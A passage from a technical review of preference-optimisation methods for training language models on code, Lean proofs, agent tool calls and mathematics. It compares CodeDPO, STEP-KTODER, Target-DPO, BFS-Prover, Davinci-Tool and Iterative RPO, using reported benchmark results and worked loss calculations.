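CodeDPO's 2024 scores are out of date. Its best result on HumanEval was 83.5, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 88.2 in a 2026 study by Zhang, Cheng and Hu before they trained it. Their study is still useful for judging CodeDPO because it tests ranking by agreement under harder conditions. Each model learned only from its own programs, with no stronger model as author and no trusted outputs.

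The experiment used 19,764 programming problems, keeping the test inputs but discarding the expected outputs. The model wrote 15 programs per problem, and each program's score was the share of programs that returned the same output, averaged over the test inputs. The highest-scoring program became the preferred program and was paired with up to three lower-scoring ones.

Plain DPO on all these pairs lowered the average benchmark scores of CodeLlama 7B by 2.3% and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B by 2.4%, and raised that of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B by 0.3%. A related method, which builds tests using the majority's outputs as the expected ones, also lowered the first two models' scores and slightly raised the third's. SFT on the preferred programs did worse than DPO on all three models, lowering their scores by 2.3% to 6.8%.

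The trouble was mostly with hard problems. When a model cannot solve a problem, its programs tend to fail in different ways, and the most popular answer is simply the most popular mistake. Zhang, Cheng and Hu therefore group the programs by behaviour and compute the entropy

$$H=-\sum_j q_j\log q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the share of programs in group $j$. If 12 of 15 programs agree, two others agree with each other and one stands alone, the entropy is 0.63. If all 15 behave differently, it is 2.71. The team discarded problems with high entropy, as well as those with zero entropy, where all the programs behave alike and no pair is possible. They also gave each pair a weight in the DPO loss equal to the preferred program's agreement score.

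With both changes, the three models gained 3.3%, 2.7% and 4.0%. Filtering mattered more than weighting, and plain DPO on the filtered pairs was enough to beat the starting models. For DeepSeek-Coder, the main experiment used 6,372 pairs instead of 46,734.

They then used the discarded outputs to check the labels. With the loosest filter on DeepSeek-Coder, only about 15% of pairs had a correct preferred program and a wrong dispreferred one, compared with over 60% with the strictest filter. But the best model came from a setting in between, because the strictest filter left too few problems to learn from.

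This makes CodeDPO's use of DeepSeekCoder-v2 look more important than the paper suggests. CodeDPO argues that its method removes the need for powerful models, but agreement is a much better guide when a strong model writes the programs and the tasks are fairly easy. The comparison isn't exact, since the 2026 study used different problems and had no model-written tests.

Other recent work again relies on a trusted program for its tests. According to *Code-A1* (2026), a common approach is to filter generated tests using a solution from a more capable model, much as PLUM did. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a model writes code that generates test inputs, and trusted reference programs supply the outputs. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps only tests that the reference code passes, and the remaining tests caught 92.6% of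 deliberately broken functions.

Training can also improve the tests a model writes. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward tests that accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones. Test accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose from 36% to 81% on LiveCodeBench and from 21% to 82% on Codeforces. They then used reinforcement learning to train a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to code, using tests written by a smaller model trained in the same way as the first. The copy's coding improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. However, to train the test writers, they needed about 4,500 problems that already had trusted tests, so that they could tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

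## Checking parts of an output: functions in a program, steps in a proof, single tool calls

CodeDPO and most similar methods give each program a single label, which doesn't show where a fault is. One wrong comparison in the code therefore makes the whole program a dispreferred output. DPO then lowers the log-probability of that output, weighting every token equally. In a 200-token program with one wrong token, training pushes the other 199 down just as hard. Those correct tokens also occur in preferred programs, where training pushes them up, so the unwanted effects partly cancel over many pairs.

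A program can often check the parts of an output as well as the whole. Functions can have their own tests, a proof compiler accepts or rejects each step, and a simulated environment can return an agent to an earlier point in a task to try something else. These checks differ in what they guarantee about the preferred side of a preference pair. A step in a finished proof definitely can lead to a proof, but a tool call made before a success may have contributed little to it.

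### Testing each function: STEP-KTODER

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* introduces STEP-KTODER, a version of KTO that learns from labels on individual functions as well as on whole programs. It adapts Step-KTO, a method for mathematics in which a trained model judges each reasoning step, by replacing that model with tests.

The team built the training data in four stages:

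1. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct rewrote known solutions to programming problems as several functions each. The team kept a rewrite only if it still passed the original tests, which left 5,018 of 8,599 problems.
2. The same model wrote test inputs for each function, and the reference version of the function supplied the expected outputs. This gets around the test oracle problem, because no model has to guess the right answer. About 83% of the testable functions ended up with at least one valid test.
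3. The team removed the function bodies, which left a skeleton of names, inputs and descriptions. The model in training filled in each skeleton eight times.
4. The original tests labelled each whole program. To label a function, the team inserted it into the reference program, left every other function as it was, and ran the function's own tests.

The last stage lets a correct function keep its good label even when another function in the same program is broken. The team kept at most one passing and one failing program per problem, and favoured failing programs that contained both good and bad functions. Building the data for a 3-billion-parameter model took about 78 GPU-hours, mostly for writing tests.

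The whole-program part of the loss is ordinary KTO. For function $i$, the implicit reward covers only the tokens $s_i$ that belong to it:

$$\hat r_i=\beta\sum_{t\in s_i}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

The KTO formula then gives the function's value $v_i$, with passing functions as good examples, failing ones as bad, and a baseline computed from the KL divergence on that function. With equal weights for good and bad examples, the loss for a program with $n$ functions is

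$$\mathcal L=(1-v)+\frac{\lambda_{\text{step}}}{n}\sum_i(1-v_i)$$

where $v$ is the KTO value of the whole program. The sum leaves out functions without a valid test. If fewer than two functions have one, only the first term applies, because a label on the only function in a program mostly repeats the program's own label. The main experiments set $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ to 1.

To see how the whole-program and function terms combine, suppose a failing program has one correct function and one faulty one. At the start of training, all the implicit rewards and baselines are zero, and the slope of the sigmoid is 1/4. The whole-program term therefore pushes the log-probability of every token down with strength $\beta/4$. The function term is divided by two, so its strength is $\beta/8$. It pushes tokens in the faulty function further down, for a total of $3\beta/8$, and tokens in the correct function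 up, which leaves a net downward push of $\beta/8$ on them.

The correct function still loses probability, but only a third as fast as the faulty one. In a program with four functions, the ratio is three fifths. Doubling $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ would stop the correct function from losing probability in the two-function case, but it gave slightly worse results in the experiments.

### One or two more problems solved

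The clearest differences were on BigCodeBench Hard. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that it has 148 tasks, chosen from the 1,140 in the full benchmark. The tasks require using existing software libraries. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) reports an average of 2.8 libraries per task across the full benchmark. The table converts the reported pass rates into numbers of tasks solved. Target-DPO is an earlier method that limits part of the DPO loss to the lines that differ between two programs.

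| Model | Before | DPO | Target-DPO | KTO | STEP-KTODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 15 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 16 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 19 |

STEP-KTODER's headline improvement of 26.7% over the untrained 3B model is a rise from 0.101 to 0.128, or four tasks. DPO reached 0.115, two tasks fewer than STEP-KTODER. The 11.5% improvement over KTO on the 1.5B model is a difference of one task.

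Results were similar on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 268 problems, of which the 3B model solved 27 before training, 30 after DPO or Target-DPO, 31 after KTO and 34 after STEP-KTODER. The other two models each solved one more problem after STEP-KTODER. The ranking of the methods varied on easier benchmarks. DPO beat STEP-KTODER on MBPP with the 1.5B model, but the 3B model solved four fewer HumanEval problems after DPO than after STEP-KTODER.

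The team repeated the KTO and STEP-KTODER runs on the 3B model with three random seeds. On BigCodeBench Hard, the mean pass rate was 0.113 for KTO, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and 0.128 for STEP-KTODER, which solved 19 tasks every time. On LiveCodeBench, the mean was 0.109 for KTO and 0.123 for STEP-KTODER, both with a standard deviation of 0.006. STEP-KTODER scored higher than KTO in all three matched comparisons on both benchmarks, so the gain is probably not due to chance in a single training run.

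Variation between seeds doesn't measure how much the result depends on which problems are in the test set. For a pass rate of 13% on 148 tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is about 2.8 percentage points, or four tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in the difference, but a lead of two tasks is still weak evidence.

DPO itself did little for these models. Across three models and seven benchmarks, it raised 15 scores, left five unchanged and lowered one, and no score moved by more than 1.4 percentage points. CodeDPO's gains had been much larger. The models in the later study had already been through extensive instruction training, so they had fewer easy errors left to correct, and they learned from their own programs instead of a stronger model's. The training also made only one pass over the data and updated only a small set of added weights,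 a technique called LoRA. The 3B model had at most about 3,200 DPO pairs, if those pairs contained only its own programs.

The comparison between DPO and KTO is not quite even. KTO had twice DPO's learning rate and could use unpaired programs. On the Qwen models, it also trained on the 5,018 rewritten reference solutions. KTO and STEP-KTODER used the same programs and settings, so the difference between those two columns, one or two tasks on each model, is the best estimate of what the function labels add. None of these models is recent by 2026 standards, and the study does not show whether stronger ones would gain as much.

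### Do the labels find the fault?

The team tested the function labels more directly by repairing programs. They took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions and replaced the failing functions with the reference versions, after which 74.9% of the programs passed the original tests. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed their tests repaired 1.2%. The random figure is fairly high because these programs have only two or three tested functions on average, so a random choice often includes the faulty one.

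About a quarter of the programs still failed after the repair, probably because the function tests had missed another fault. One program in the dataset had to decide whether a pile of left and right shoes could be sorted into matching pairs. One of its functions wrongly checked whether all the sizes were different, but the only valid test for that function used an empty pile, so both of the program's functions got good labels. A good label means only that a function behaved like the reference on about five small inputs.

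A function can also fail its own tests when the whole program passes, which happened in 1,397 instances in the 3B model's training data. In a scheduling problem, for example, one function left out a lower limit on the number of time slots, and no input in the original test suite exposed the mistake. Under whole-program labels, this function would count as a good example. When the team dropped the function labels from programs where they conflicted with the whole-program label, the score on BigCodeBench Hard fell from 19 tasks to 17, the same as KTO.

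The whole-program term is also needed. Training on function labels alone left the 3B model at about its original score on BigCodeBench Hard. A program can fail even when each of its functions passes its tests, and only the whole-program tests detect that.

### Replacing the tests with a language model

Having a language model read the code and judge each function would save the work of writing and running tests, but GPT-5.4 mini wrongly rejected nearly half of the functions that passed. The team gave it 88,469 functions with their tests and asked it to predict whether each would pass. Its predictions were correct for 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones.

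Overall agreement was 73.2% on a sample with about as many failing functions as passing ones. In the 3B model's training data, however, passing functions outnumber failing ones by about 2.5 to 1. If the error rates stay the same, agreement would drop to 64%, and more than half of the functions that GPT-5.4 mini marks as faulty would be correct.

Training on these labels made the 3B model worse. It solved 14 tasks on BigCodeBench Hard, compared with 19 when the labels came from running the tests, 17 with no function labels and 15 before training. On LiveCodeBench, the number of problems it solved fell from 34 to 30. A stronger judge might well do better, and this one had to predict the results without running anything. When tests already exist, running them takes less compute than having a model predict the outcome.

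### Whose mistakes are in the data?

STEP-KTODER normally trains a model on programs that the model itself wrote. To see how much this matters, the team instead trained DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, with the same skeletons and tests. On BigCodeBench Hard, the KTO and STEP-KTODER models each solved one task fewer. On LiveCodeBench, the KTO model dropped from 34 problems solved to 30, and the STEP-KTODER model from 35 to 34. HumanEval scores rose slightly.

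Most of these changes are too small to mean much by themselves, but they point in the same direction as what Miao and colleagues found when they trained DeepSeek-Coder on another model's pairs. The team suggests that log-ratios become unreliable on text the reference model would rarely write, and that the function term is less affected because it sums over fewer tokens.

### Target-DPO: penalising only the changed lines

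Target-DPO locates faults by comparing two versions of a program, without testing their parts separately. In *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a program with tests and then debug it for up to five rounds. The version that passed became the preferred output, and an earlier version became the dispreferred one. A line-by-line comparison identified the changes. The loss uses the whole preferred program but only the changed lines of the dispreferred one.

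Plain DPO did poorly on these 59,000 pairs, in which the two programs are often nearly identical. It lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B from 43.9 to 41.1, while Target-DPO raised it to 55.3. Much of that difference may come from Target-DPO training the model to imitate the preferred programs. In plain DPO, the lines before the first change have the same log-ratios in both programs and cancel out of the margin. Target-DPO removes these lines only from the rejected program, so training raises their probability, much as SFT would. When Wu and colleagues limited the loss to the changed lines in both programs, the model struggled to write complete programs.

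The comparison with SFT supports the same conclusion. On a slightly different set of benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B averaged 52.1 before training, 63.2 after SFT on the preferred programs, and 65.3 after Target-DPO with an added SFT term. This model had no prior instruction training, so it had a lot to gain from GPT-4o's examples. CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, which already had instruction training, went from 58.4 to 60.2 with SFT and 62.5 with Target-DPO.

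This also helps explain why Target-DPO had so little effect in the STEP-KTODER study, where all the models already had instruction training. The study's reproduction of Target-DPO used LoRA and a learning rate 20 times lower than the original for 7B models, so it was a weak test of the method.

### Steps in a proof

A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, which lists the known facts and the goals that remain. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to propose tactics one at a time. A search program picks a promising state, samples several tactics from the model and runs them in Lean. Each tactic finishes the proof, produces a new state or causes an error.

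A successful proof search also produces preference pairs. For any state in the finished proof, the preferred output is the tactic the proof used, and the dispreferred output is a tactic that the model tried in the same state and Lean rejected. Both labels are highly reliable, because the rejected tactic cannot run in that state and the search completed a proof from the preferred one. The preferred tactic may still be a poor step, since a finished proof can contain detours.

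Xin and colleagues got a very small gain from applying DPO after SFT on all the successful steps from ten rounds of search. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics with 244 test problems, the share of problems proved rose from 64.58% to 64.98% with 64 search attempts per problem, and from 70.38% to 70.83% with 2,048. Each difference is about one problem. They describe the improvement as consistent, but repeated 64-attempt runs varied by three to four points.

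One likely reason is that Lean already catches invalid tactics during the search. Avoiding them saves some attempts, but a valid tactic that doesn't lead to a proof can waste more, because the search may use its whole budget exploring what follows. BFS-Prover's pairs include no such tactics as dispreferred examples.

*OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a proof step that is valid but unhelpful. The goal is to prove that a sum of the form $\sum_i(u_i\log(u_i/v_i)-u_i+v_i)$ is never negative. Splitting off the $v_i$ terms looks helpful because their sum is clearly positive. But the remaining terms can have a negative sum, so trying to prove the two parts separately fails.

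They tested their 7-billion-parameter model on 400 problems from the mathematics of optimisation. The table shows how many it proved.

| Training | 1 search attempt | 32 search attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated search and SFT | 115 | 200 |
| Then DPO, including only invalid tactics as dispreferred | 124 | 208 |
| Then DPO, including unhelpful tactics too | 145 | 214 |
| The same, with less weight on unlikely tokens | 151 | 221 |

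Adding the unhelpful tactics let the model solve 21 more problems with one attempt, but only six more with 32 attempts. This is consistent with the model having learned to avoid dead ends, which matter most when the search budget is small. The labels for preferred tactics are still guaranteed, but the extra labels are less certain. A tactic counts as unhelpful if the search found no proof after it within the budget, and a longer search might have found one.

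DPO was not essential to later progress on miniF2F. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, which proved 95.08% of the problems without DPO. It trains only on steps from successful proofs, leaving out those that the model found very likely or very unlikely. The score does not show that dropping DPO helped, because the system also has a second model that breaks theorems into smaller goals and a larger version of the prover, with 32 billion parameters.

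### One decision in a long task

A tool-using agent may make dozens of calls to search records, change bookings or send messages before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded. Usually no compiler rejects a bad call along the way. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged single decisions by what happened afterwards, in simulated environments that they could restore to any earlier state.

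The model, a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion parameters, first worked through a whole task. At up to ten points in that run, the team restored the environment and sampled two alternative turns. After each alternative, the model continued to the end, always choosing the most likely next token. A program checked the final result against every requirement of the task. If one alternative led to success and another to failure, the two turns became a preference pair. The DPO loss covered only those turns, about 70 tokens each, which followed a shared history averaging 3,340 tokens.

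Here the preferred side has a weaker guarantee than in Lean, because the chosen turn is only known to have led to success once, when this particular model continued from it. The rejected turn may have been reasonable, and the failure due to a later mistake. If the model would succeed 60% of the time after one turn and 50% after another, with independent outcomes, one trial of each would produce a pair half the time, and 40% of those pairs would have the worse turn as the preferred side. A trial that always continues with the most likely token is repeatable but may still be unrepresentative. Running several varied continuations per turn would give a better estimate but take more compute.

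The team collected 1,150 pairs and applied DPO after SFT on 30,395 successful demonstrations. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4 (function calls over several turns) | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas (tools from many sources) | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

DPO contributed less than a tenth of the total gain on each benchmark. With it, the model solved three more of the 89 tasks on MCP-Atlas. On τ²-bench, it solved seven more of the 114 retail tasks, while its telecom score stayed the same. On BFCL, it gained a net 17 tasks out of 800, 16 of them in the category where the user leaves out a necessary detail. DPO on single turns could plausibly help there, because whether to ask for the detail or guess it is a single decision with a large effect on the outcome. Yuan and colleagues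 compared DPO on single turns with SFT alone, so their results don't show whether pairs of whole conversations would have worked as well.

Pairs of this kind are also hard to collect, because many decisions do not change the outcome. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) trained an agent in a text-based household game to decide when to use a stored skill. Branching at every point where the agent used a skill yielded fewer pairs per game than branching at random points, because using the skill and skipping it often led to the same result. Branching where the model was uncertain yielded about as many pairs as random branching, and using the skill was the preferred choice in more of them.

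A checker that evaluates each action immediately does not have to wait for the final result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such a checker for agents that operate websites. For example, if the goal requires high priority and the agent selects low, that action fails. The preferred output is an action that passed in another attempt at the same page. Later mistakes do not affect this label, but it guarantees only that the action satisfied the checker. The attempt it came from may still have failed.

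## Right and wrong answers in mathematics, over repeated rounds of sampling

Checking a maths answer takes a single comparison, so a team can easily build new preference pairs from the improved model after every round of training. Sampling the solutions takes more compute, so it matters how much each new round helps and how often the samples need replacing.

### Four rounds of Iterative RPO

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama 2 70B Chat, a general-purpose chat model, in repeated rounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each round of their method (Iterative RPO) had four steps:

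1. The current model wrote 30 step-by-step solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known one.
3. The team paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to ten pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct ones so that every problem had at least one.
4. Training started from the current model, with a frozen copy of it as the reference model. The trained model then wrote the solutions for the next round.

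The loss adds a likelihood term to DPO:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Here $m$ is the reward margin, $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred solution, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term. This term is ordinary SFT on the preferred solution, much like the one in CodeDPO. Pang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1.

With these settings, the likelihood term is initially weaker than the DPO part. For a 200-token solution, it pushes up the log-probability of each preferred token with a strength of 1/200, or 0.005, while the DPO part pushes with a strength of $\beta/2$, or 0.05. The DPO part weakens as the margin grows, and the two are equal at a margin of about 2.9. Unlike the likelihood term, the DPO part also pushes the dispreferred solution down, so its effects partly cancel on steps that both solutions share.

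The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, on the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge, and on the competition problems of MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Iterative RPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
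| Iterative RPO, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Iterative RPO, round 4 | 81.6 | not run | not run |

Most of the gain on GSM8K came in the first round, and the fourth added only about seven correct answers on 1,319 problems. The second round helped mainly because its samples were new. When the team doubled the number of first-round pairs instead, accuracy reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round.

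Later rounds also yielded fewer wrong answers to train on. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer got many of the training questions wrong. For the last two rounds on GSM8K, the team raised the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied, hoping to collect enough incorrect solutions.

In the first round, leaving out the likelihood term lowered accuracy by 11 points on GSM8K, 5 on MATH and 2 on ARC-Challenge. Without the term, training on GSM8K lowered the probability of the correct solutions, though less than that of the incorrect ones. SFT on the correct solutions raised their probability, but it raised that of the incorrect solutions almost as much.

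### When the likelihood term hurts

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that the same term made one of their models worse. To solve a problem, each model writes Python code, an interpreter runs it and returns the output, and the model continues, for up to six turns.

The DPO loss excludes the interpreter's messages because the policy does not write them. If the same code always produces the same output, excluding them matches the theory exactly, because the interpreter's probabilities are the same under the policy and the reference model and cancel in the log-ratio. If the tool's output is random, a correction term remains. In practice, Gemma 1.1 7B finished at 83.9% on GSM8K and 51.2% on MATH when the loss excluded the messages, compared with 81.7% and 48.9% when it included them.

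Before DPO, training on up to 510,000 worked solutions from another model raised this model's GSM8K score to 77.5%. Three rounds of DPO then raised it to 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9%. With the likelihood term, the final GSM8K score was 81.7%, and the MATH score was 1.7 points lower than without the term.

Xiong and colleagues suspected that the starting point explained the conflict with Iterative RPO. They gave a fresh copy of Gemma just 100 steps of SFT, enough to learn to use Python, and ran one round of DPO. This time the likelihood term helped. The table compares their GSM8K results with those of Pang and colleagues.

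| Starting model | Before DPO | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B, full SFT (three rounds) | 77.5 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, 100 steps of SFT (one round) | 50.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (one round) | 55.6 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat after SFT on its correct solutions (one round) | 65.2 | 60.3 | 73.1 |

A model that still has to learn to write good solutions can gain from extra imitation, which fits the first three rows. The last row is harder to explain, because Llama had already been through SFT and still needed the term. One possible reason is that this SFT was much weaker, since it used mostly Llama's own solutions and left the model performing far below what it could reach.

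Another possible explanation is the amount of DPO training. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 updates per round, while Gemma was usually at its best after 150 to 600, with a learning rate a little over half as high. Xiong and colleagues report that a higher learning rate destroyed the model's reasoning within a few steps. Fewer updates at a lower learning rate may avoid the damage that the likelihood term repairs. Neither team varied the starting point and the amount of training separately, so both explanations remain open.

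Xiong and colleagues argue that the term did harm by making the model's solutions too alike, which left the model with less to learn from in later rounds. With the term, the best model came from the second round instead of the third. Partway through the third round, the preferred solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it, even though the model trained without it was more accurate.

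### How often does the model need new samples?

Iterative RPO replaced its samples after thousands of updates, and GRPO usually does so after every one. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the range in between. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a pool of about 260,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition and school problems. They had removed proofs and multiple-choice questions, as well as synthetic problems, whose answers might be wrong.

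One copy of the model wrote solutions while another trained on them. Every $s$ updates, the team copied the latest weights to the first copy. In offline DPO they never copied the weights, so all the samples came from the starting model. In online DPO they copied them after every update, and in semi-online DPO after every 10 or 100.

A program called Math-Verify marked the answers and recognised equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. For each problem, DPO used one correct and one incorrect solution, both chosen at random. GRPO used eight solutions per problem and always sampled from the latest model. The table shows average accuracy over 50 attempts per problem on MATH-500, held-out NuminaMath problems and the AMC 2023 competition.

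| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500. Among the runs with refreshed samples, the differences were mostly within the standard errors, which are about 1.2 points on MATH-500, 0.5 on NuminaMath and 5 on AMC 2023. Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after each one, and DPO did as well as GRPO.

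The comparison between offline and refreshed DPO is confounded because the refreshed runs also replaced the reference model with newer copies of the policy, while offline DPO kept the original. A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by using the same fixed reference model in every run. For this experiment, the team trained on ordinary chat requests and used a learned reward model to rank the responses. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO raised the score from 27.8 to 38.2, and online DPO raised it to 50.4. GRPO reached 54.3, though online DPO was ahead on the other three measures. New samples clearly helped on this task, so they probably account for much of the gap in mathematics too.

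GRPO uses every sampled solution, but this gave it no visible advantage. When Lanchantin and colleagues changed DPO to pair every correct solution with every incorrect one, the results barely changed. Increasing GRPO's group size from 8 solutions to 12 did not help either, although a group of 4 was too small.

The likelihood term made no difference in these runs, whether the samples were online or semi-online. According to the team, this is because the preferred solutions did not lose much probability in the first place. The reported results for this term now include a large gain, a loss and no effect.

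Semi-online training saves time because many machines can generate solutions in parallel between refreshes, without waiting for the next update. The saving is greatest when models are large and slow to sample from. However, the experiments cover only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and training on the chat task was too unstable with a gap of 100 updates between refreshes.

### Why old samples lose value

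A preference pair from an earlier round is still labelled correctly, because whether an answer is right doesn't change as the model is trained. But the pair may show a mistake that the model no longer makes.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, misreads the question 30% of the time and makes an arithmetic error 10% of the time. Misreadings are three quarters of its wrong solutions, so they are the rejected solution in about three quarters of the preference pairs. After training on these pairs, the model is right 85% of the time, misreads the question 3% of the time and makes an arithmetic error 12% of the time. Four fifths of the wrong solutions in new samples would then contain an arithmetic error, compared with about a quarter in the old pairs.

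Further training on the old pairs achieves little. Lowering a mistake's log-probability by 1 removes about 63% of its remaining probability. That is 19 percentage points for a mistake that happens 30% of the time, but only 2 for one that happens 3% of the time. The gradient weight of the old pairs also shrinks as their margins grow, and the old data doesn't include any mistakes that first appeared during training.

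Samples can also be too similar to each other. Over three rounds, the share of correct solutions from Xiong and colleagues' Gemma model rose from 47% to 76%, and the solutions became less varied. The team took 20 of the 30 samples per problem from the current model and 10 from the previous one. Taking all 30 from the current model lowered the final MATH score from 51.2% to 49.5%, probably because the samples were then less varied.

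Increasing the number of samples per problem from six to 12 raised the final MATH score from 49.2% to 51.2%, but increasing it to 30 brought no further gain. In the first round, six samples per problem covered 60% of the problems, 12 covered 83% and 30 covered 92.5%.

Lanchantin and colleagues also saw variety decline. In all their maths runs with refreshed samples, the model's next-token probabilities became much more concentrated. They tried to counter this by directly rewarding a wider spread, but could not find a setting that reliably kept the spread stable.

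Researchers still debate how fresh the training data needs to be. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a family of methods related to DPO can't keep exploring between refreshes, so the quality of the collected data limits them more than compute does. The results at 100 updates suggest that this limit is mild if refreshes are reasonably frequent. Online methods also tolerate some delay, and *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares them at delays from 8 to 128.

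### More reliable, but on mostly the same problems

Repeated rounds mainly make a model more consistent on problems it could already solve some of the time. Xiong and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of $n$ attempts was correct. DPO raised the share of problems solved for small $n$, but with more than 16 attempts the trained models were no better than the SFT model they started from. This is consistent with the formula for the optimal policy, which only reweights outputs that the reference model can already write.

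*Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a similar pattern on logic problems with machine-checked reasoning. The SFT and DPO versions of its 4-billion-parameter model both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved another 8. For the 27-billion-parameter model, these counts were 7 and 0. DPO improved reliability more clearly, raising the larger model's rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points over SFT.

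Consistency still matters, because most users ask a question once. It also helps explain why training can work without an answer key. If a model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, a vote among its solutions will pick it, and training can teach the model to give that answer the first time. Before training, Llama 2 answered 55.6% of GSM8K problems correctly in one attempt and 70.7% with a vote among 32 attempts.

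### Training without an answer key

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, replaced the answer key with either the final answer from a solution by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, or the most common answer among the trained model's own solutions. Solutions that matched the substitute answer became preferred outputs, and the rest became dispreferred.

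They also paired partial solutions. The model wrote several endings for each partial solution, whose score was the share of those endings that reached the accepted answer. The table shows results for Mathstral 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, across the stages of training.

| Stage | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3 | 85.6 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's solutions | 61.4 | 87.3 |
| DPO with GPT-4o's answers as the key | 66.7 | 90.0 |
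| DPO with majority answers, round 1 | 67.8 | 90.8 |
| Round 2 | 68.6 | 90.3 |
| Round 3 | 68.2 | 90.4 |

The improvement on MATH, from 58.3% to 68.6%, is mostly due to GPT-4o. Its solutions and answers account for 8.4 of the 10.3 points, and the model's own votes for 1.9. On Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o's answers added 1.2 points to the SFT score, and five rounds of voting then added 2.8. The gains from voting were modest, and the Mathstral scores levelled off after two rounds.

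The same idea extends to programs. GPT-4o or another strong model writes test inputs, the model being trained writes several programs, and the most common output for each input becomes the expected output. When DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote the programs, 63% of the resulting tests agreed with a trusted program, compared with 82% when GPT-4o wrote them.

Because so many tests were wrong, Jiao and colleagues required a preferred program to pass only a minimum share of them, and clearly more than its dispreferred partner. The model then solved 17.4% of the problems in APPS, slightly more than the 16.9% it reached with real tests.

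The larger number of generated tests seems to have made up for their lower quality. Each problem had about ten generated tests and only five real ones. When the team cut the generated tests to the same number as the real ones, the score fell to 14.8%, below the model's score of 15.4% before DPO.

This start was also favourable, since the model had already learned from GPT-4o programs that passed real tests. In 2026, Zhang, Cheng and Hu gave their models no such help, and training on majority outputs lowered the scores of two of the three.

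### Right answers from wrong reasoning

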